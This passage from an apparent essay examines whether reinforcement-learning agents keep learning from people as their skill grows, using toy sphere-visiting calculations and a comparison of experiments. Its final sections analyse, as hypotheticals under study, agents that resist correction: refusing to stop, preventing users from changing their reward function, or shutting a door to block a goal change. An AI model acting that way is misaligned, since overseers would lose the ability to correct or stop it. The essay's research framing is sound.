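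Copying between machines would save much repeated learning, but it can pass on only what some machine has already learned, and even on Sutton's own view, people could fill some of the gaps. He argues that the world is too big for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance, so the agent will have to learn on the job, including the preferences of the people it works with, who are the obvious source for them. Sutton also doesn't object to knowledge from people as long as the agent can check it against its reward, which makes his ideal agent a critical social learner.

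*Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026) objects that Silver and Sutton leave out learning from others through language. With language, a person can warn an agent about a danger that they could not safely demonstrate. In GoalCycle3D, the demonstrator could only move, so a person could not explain that one route was quicker and another kinder.

### What watching is worth

Whether agents go on learning from people depends on what they gain by it. Consider an episode with time for 40 visits to spheres, where a right visit earns a point and a wrong one loses a point. A person demonstrates a perfect route, and an agent that follows it earns 40. If the agent alone would make $m$ wrong visits out of 40, it earns

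$$(40 - m) - m = 40 - 2m$$

so the demonstration is worth $2m$ points to it.

| The agent without the person | Score alone | Value of following the person |
|---|---|---|
| Stays away from the spheres | 0 | 40 |
| Experiments, with 4 wrong visits | 32 | 8 |
| Finds shortcuts, with 42 right visits and 1 wrong one | 41 | 0 |

In the last row, the agent would lose a point by following the person all the way. If it watched one lap and then took its own shortcuts, it could still avoid the wrong visit and so gain up to two points from the person's knowledge. But that gain also disappears if the agent could have made two more right visits in the time it spent keeping up with the person for that lap.

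The person demonstrates equally well in every row. The value of the demonstration falls because the agent improves, and as it falls, training gives the agent less reason to watch. The simpler GoalCycle3D agent moved from copying to independence in this way, and the full curriculum delayed that change by making the tasks harder. Designers could try the same with a real person, but only while the person can still do the harder tasks. An agent that surpasses people, as Silver and Sutton hope, will eventually reach tasks that no person can demonstrate.

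People may want an agent to become independent at a task. But independence causes problems if the designer relied on copying to teach the agent something besides skill, such as a habit of keeping clear of people, and the agent drops that habit when it stops copying.

### When only the person knows the aim

The calculation changes if the person knows what counts as success and the agent doesn't. Suppose there are red and blue spheres, and the person wants the agent to visit only one colour. The agent earns a point for each visit to that colour and loses one for each visit to the other. As in an assistance game, the agent doesn't see its points during the episode.

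If both colours are equally likely, the agent alone earns 0 on average, however skilled it is. If it learns the colour by watching the person, the agent earns 40. A faster agent that fits in 80 visits still averages 0 alone, but earns 80 with the person's help. Greater skill therefore doesn't replace the person's information, and can make it more valuable.

This depends on hiding the points from the agent. If the agent could see them, it could learn the right colour by trying one sphere. It would guess wrong half of the time and lose two points when it did, so watching a demonstrator would save it only one point on average. By the same reasoning, an agent that sees the output of Silver and Sutton's reward network at every step may have little need to watch the user. The user would still guide the agent, but through changes to the reward network.

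Even with the points hidden, the person's information becomes less valuable as the agent gets to know the person. Let $p$ be the agent's confidence in the more likely colour, and $N$ the number of visits. Acting on its best guess earns $N(2p-1)$ on average, so learning the true aim is worth

$$N - N(2p - 1) = 2N(1-p)$$

| Agent's confidence | Value with 40 visits | Value with 80 visits |
|---|---|---|
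| 50% | 40 | 80 |
| 95% | 4 | 8 |
| 99% | 0.8 | 1.6 |

An agent that has worked with someone for a year may reasonably be 99% confident on most days that it knows what they want. The remaining 1% includes the days when the person has changed their mind, which is when the agent needs to watch them. An agent whose confidence comes from a wrong model of the person will also see little reason to check again. If the goal is hidden, even a skilled agent has to learn it from the person, but the person can still lose influence once the agent is certain it knows the goal.

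### The cases compared

The table sets Silver and Sutton's proposal beside the main experiments. "Copying" here includes watching a person to find out an aim.

| Case | What the demonstrator knows | Who sets the reward | Does copying outlast the agent's own competence? | Tested with people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-room maze (Borsa and colleagues) | Where the goal is | The designers | The teacher made no difference when the learner could see the goal | No |
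| Goal Cycle (Ndousse and colleagues) | How to find the order | The designers | In one agent, which could play alone and still followed experts in a harder game | No |
| GoalCycle3D (Bhoopchand and colleagues) | The order | The designers | Not in an unchanging world, but a curriculum of harder tasks sustained it | One person, recorded |
| Lemons and plums (Woodward and colleagues) | Which fruit is worth collecting | The designers, using an aim hidden from the assistant | Watching stays useful while the aim is hidden | Ten people, live |
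| Minecraft houses (Laidlaw and colleagues) | The plan of the house | The designers, using a plan hidden from the assistant | Watching stays useful while the plan is hidden | Sixteen people, live |
| Robot shown a recording (Nguyen and colleagues) | Which task to do, and how | Nobody, since training matches recordings | The robot has no separate way to learn the task | People recorded the demonstrations |
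| User-guided reward (Silver and Sutton) | What the user wants, and how the results feel | The user and the designers | Untested | No |

None of these experiments paired a live person with an agent that was already better than the person at the task. The agents that became independent had scripted demonstrators, while those that worked with live people relied on them for the goal and were no better at the task than a skilled person. The experiments therefore only indirectly support predictions about the situation Silver and Sutton expect, in which a user still directs a superhuman agent.

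### Facts, ways of acting and values

Human priors include facts, ways of acting and values, and success in passing on one kind is not evidence of success with the others. For example, the delivery robot that takes a detour around a sleeping baby might learn only that a baby sleeps in the third house, or only to take the longer street. Or it might come to value people's rest, so that in another town it would go quietly past a hospital without having seen anyone do so.

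Researchers have shown that agents can learn facts from people. The GoalCycle3D agent learned the order of the spheres from a recording of a person, and Woodward and colleagues' assistant usually learned from live players which fruit they wanted.

The evidence that agents pick up ways of acting from demonstrators is more mixed. GoalCycle3D's agent adopted its demonstrator's direction round the loop, but the researchers tested this only with bot demonstrators. Robots trained on recordings reproduce human habits, but they have no reward of their own. Neither result shows that an agent with its own reward would keep a human habit that lowered its score, and the generational experiments give reason to expect such habits to disappear.

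None of the experiments showed an agent acquiring a value from a person. The assistance experiments come closest, but there the assistant learned a fact about the person, such as a taste for plums. It acted on that taste because of the shared reward, which the designers had chosen before any person took part. If the designers had rewarded it for frustrating people, it would have used the same observations to decide which fruit to take away.

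Byrnes gives a general reason to expect this. Watching others can teach an observer facts, including what they want, without making the observer want the same things. Someone who sees Ahmed standing in a queue learns that he will get ice cream, and perhaps that he likes it, but has a reason to join the queue only if they already want ice cream. Byrnes thinks most people are different because they have innate drives to fit in and to follow those they admire, so they also pick up some of what others want. He argues that nobody yet knows how to write such drives into a reward function, although he is working on it.

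Byrnes thinks today's language models avoid the problem in another way. Their first stage of training turns what people wrote directly into what the model writes, so the model picks up human tendencies without needing a motivation to adopt them. If he is right, an agent that starts without human data loses both knowledge and the one method that, by his account, has so far made AI systems behave somewhat like decent people, and a demonstrator in its training world wouldn't replace that method.

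Sutton describes another way goals might spread. He imagines an AI sending out copies of itself to learn about different things, then merging what they bring back. That information could contain hidden goals and change the AI that absorbed it. This would transfer values, or something like them, by altering the inside of a program rather than by showing it good behaviour.

An experiment could test more directly whether agents learn values. A demonstrator could always walk around one kind of fragile object, even though doing so neither gained nor lost points. After the demonstrator left, researchers would place the agent among fragile objects of a new kind, where the shortest path went through them. An agent that had memorised a route or learned to avoid one shape would break them. An agent that took the longer way around would at least behave as if it had picked up the reason for the demonstrator's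 care. Researchers would also need to test an agent that had not seen the demonstration, in case agents avoided unfamiliar objects anyway.

### Learning from people and accepting their corrections

An agent can learn well from people and still refuse to stop when someone tells it to. Learning from a person means using their behaviour as information for earning its own reward, whereas accepting correction means letting them change its goal or switch it off, even if that lowers the reward it is currently pursuing. An agent that understands people better could be better at both, but it could also be better at evading their control.

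The GoalCycle3D agent followed its partner just as faithfully when that partner was an anti-expert, so anyone in the partner's place could have led it astray. Its faithful following doesn't show that it would be easy to correct, because no one in those tests could change what earned a point or tried to stop the agent against its interest.

Laidlaw and colleagues' assistant went further by treating people's corrections as evidence about the house plan. Correction then works for as long as the agent is unsure of the aim. By the formula above, the agent's expected gain from listening shrinks as it becomes more certain. An agent that is 99% sure of the aim would stop listening if listening took more than 0.8 points off its score in a 40-visit episode. People who need a machine to stop presumably want it to stop however confident it is.

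Silver and Sutton's two-level design also relies on correction, because users can repair the reward function only if the agent lets them. An agent that maximises its present reward could expect to earn less of that reward after the user changes the function, so it has a reason to prevent the change. An agent that instead maximises the user's long-run feedback has a reason to allow changes that will please the user, but it also has a reason to influence the feedback, and obeying the user is not the goal in either case.

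Sutton doesn't seem to regard lasting control as the aim. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued in a public discussion in 2023 that granting advanced agents autonomy may one day be desirable, and even necessary. When Patel suggested giving AI good values as parents do with children, Sutton asked whether there are any values that everybody accepts, though he agreed that change should not be imposed on people. His disagreement with Byrnes is therefore partly about how much control people should keep, and experiments can help only with the technical part.

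A small test in a world like GoalCycle3D could distinguish an agent that accepts correction from one that has only learned to learn from people. Halfway through an episode, a person would enter through a door and change the rewarded order of goals to one that earned fewer points. The agent could give up a point beforehand to close the door. An agent that had only learned to learn from people would watch closely while the person demonstrated a useful order, but would shut the door once it discovered that visits to change the order lowered its score. An agent that accepted correction would leave the door open.
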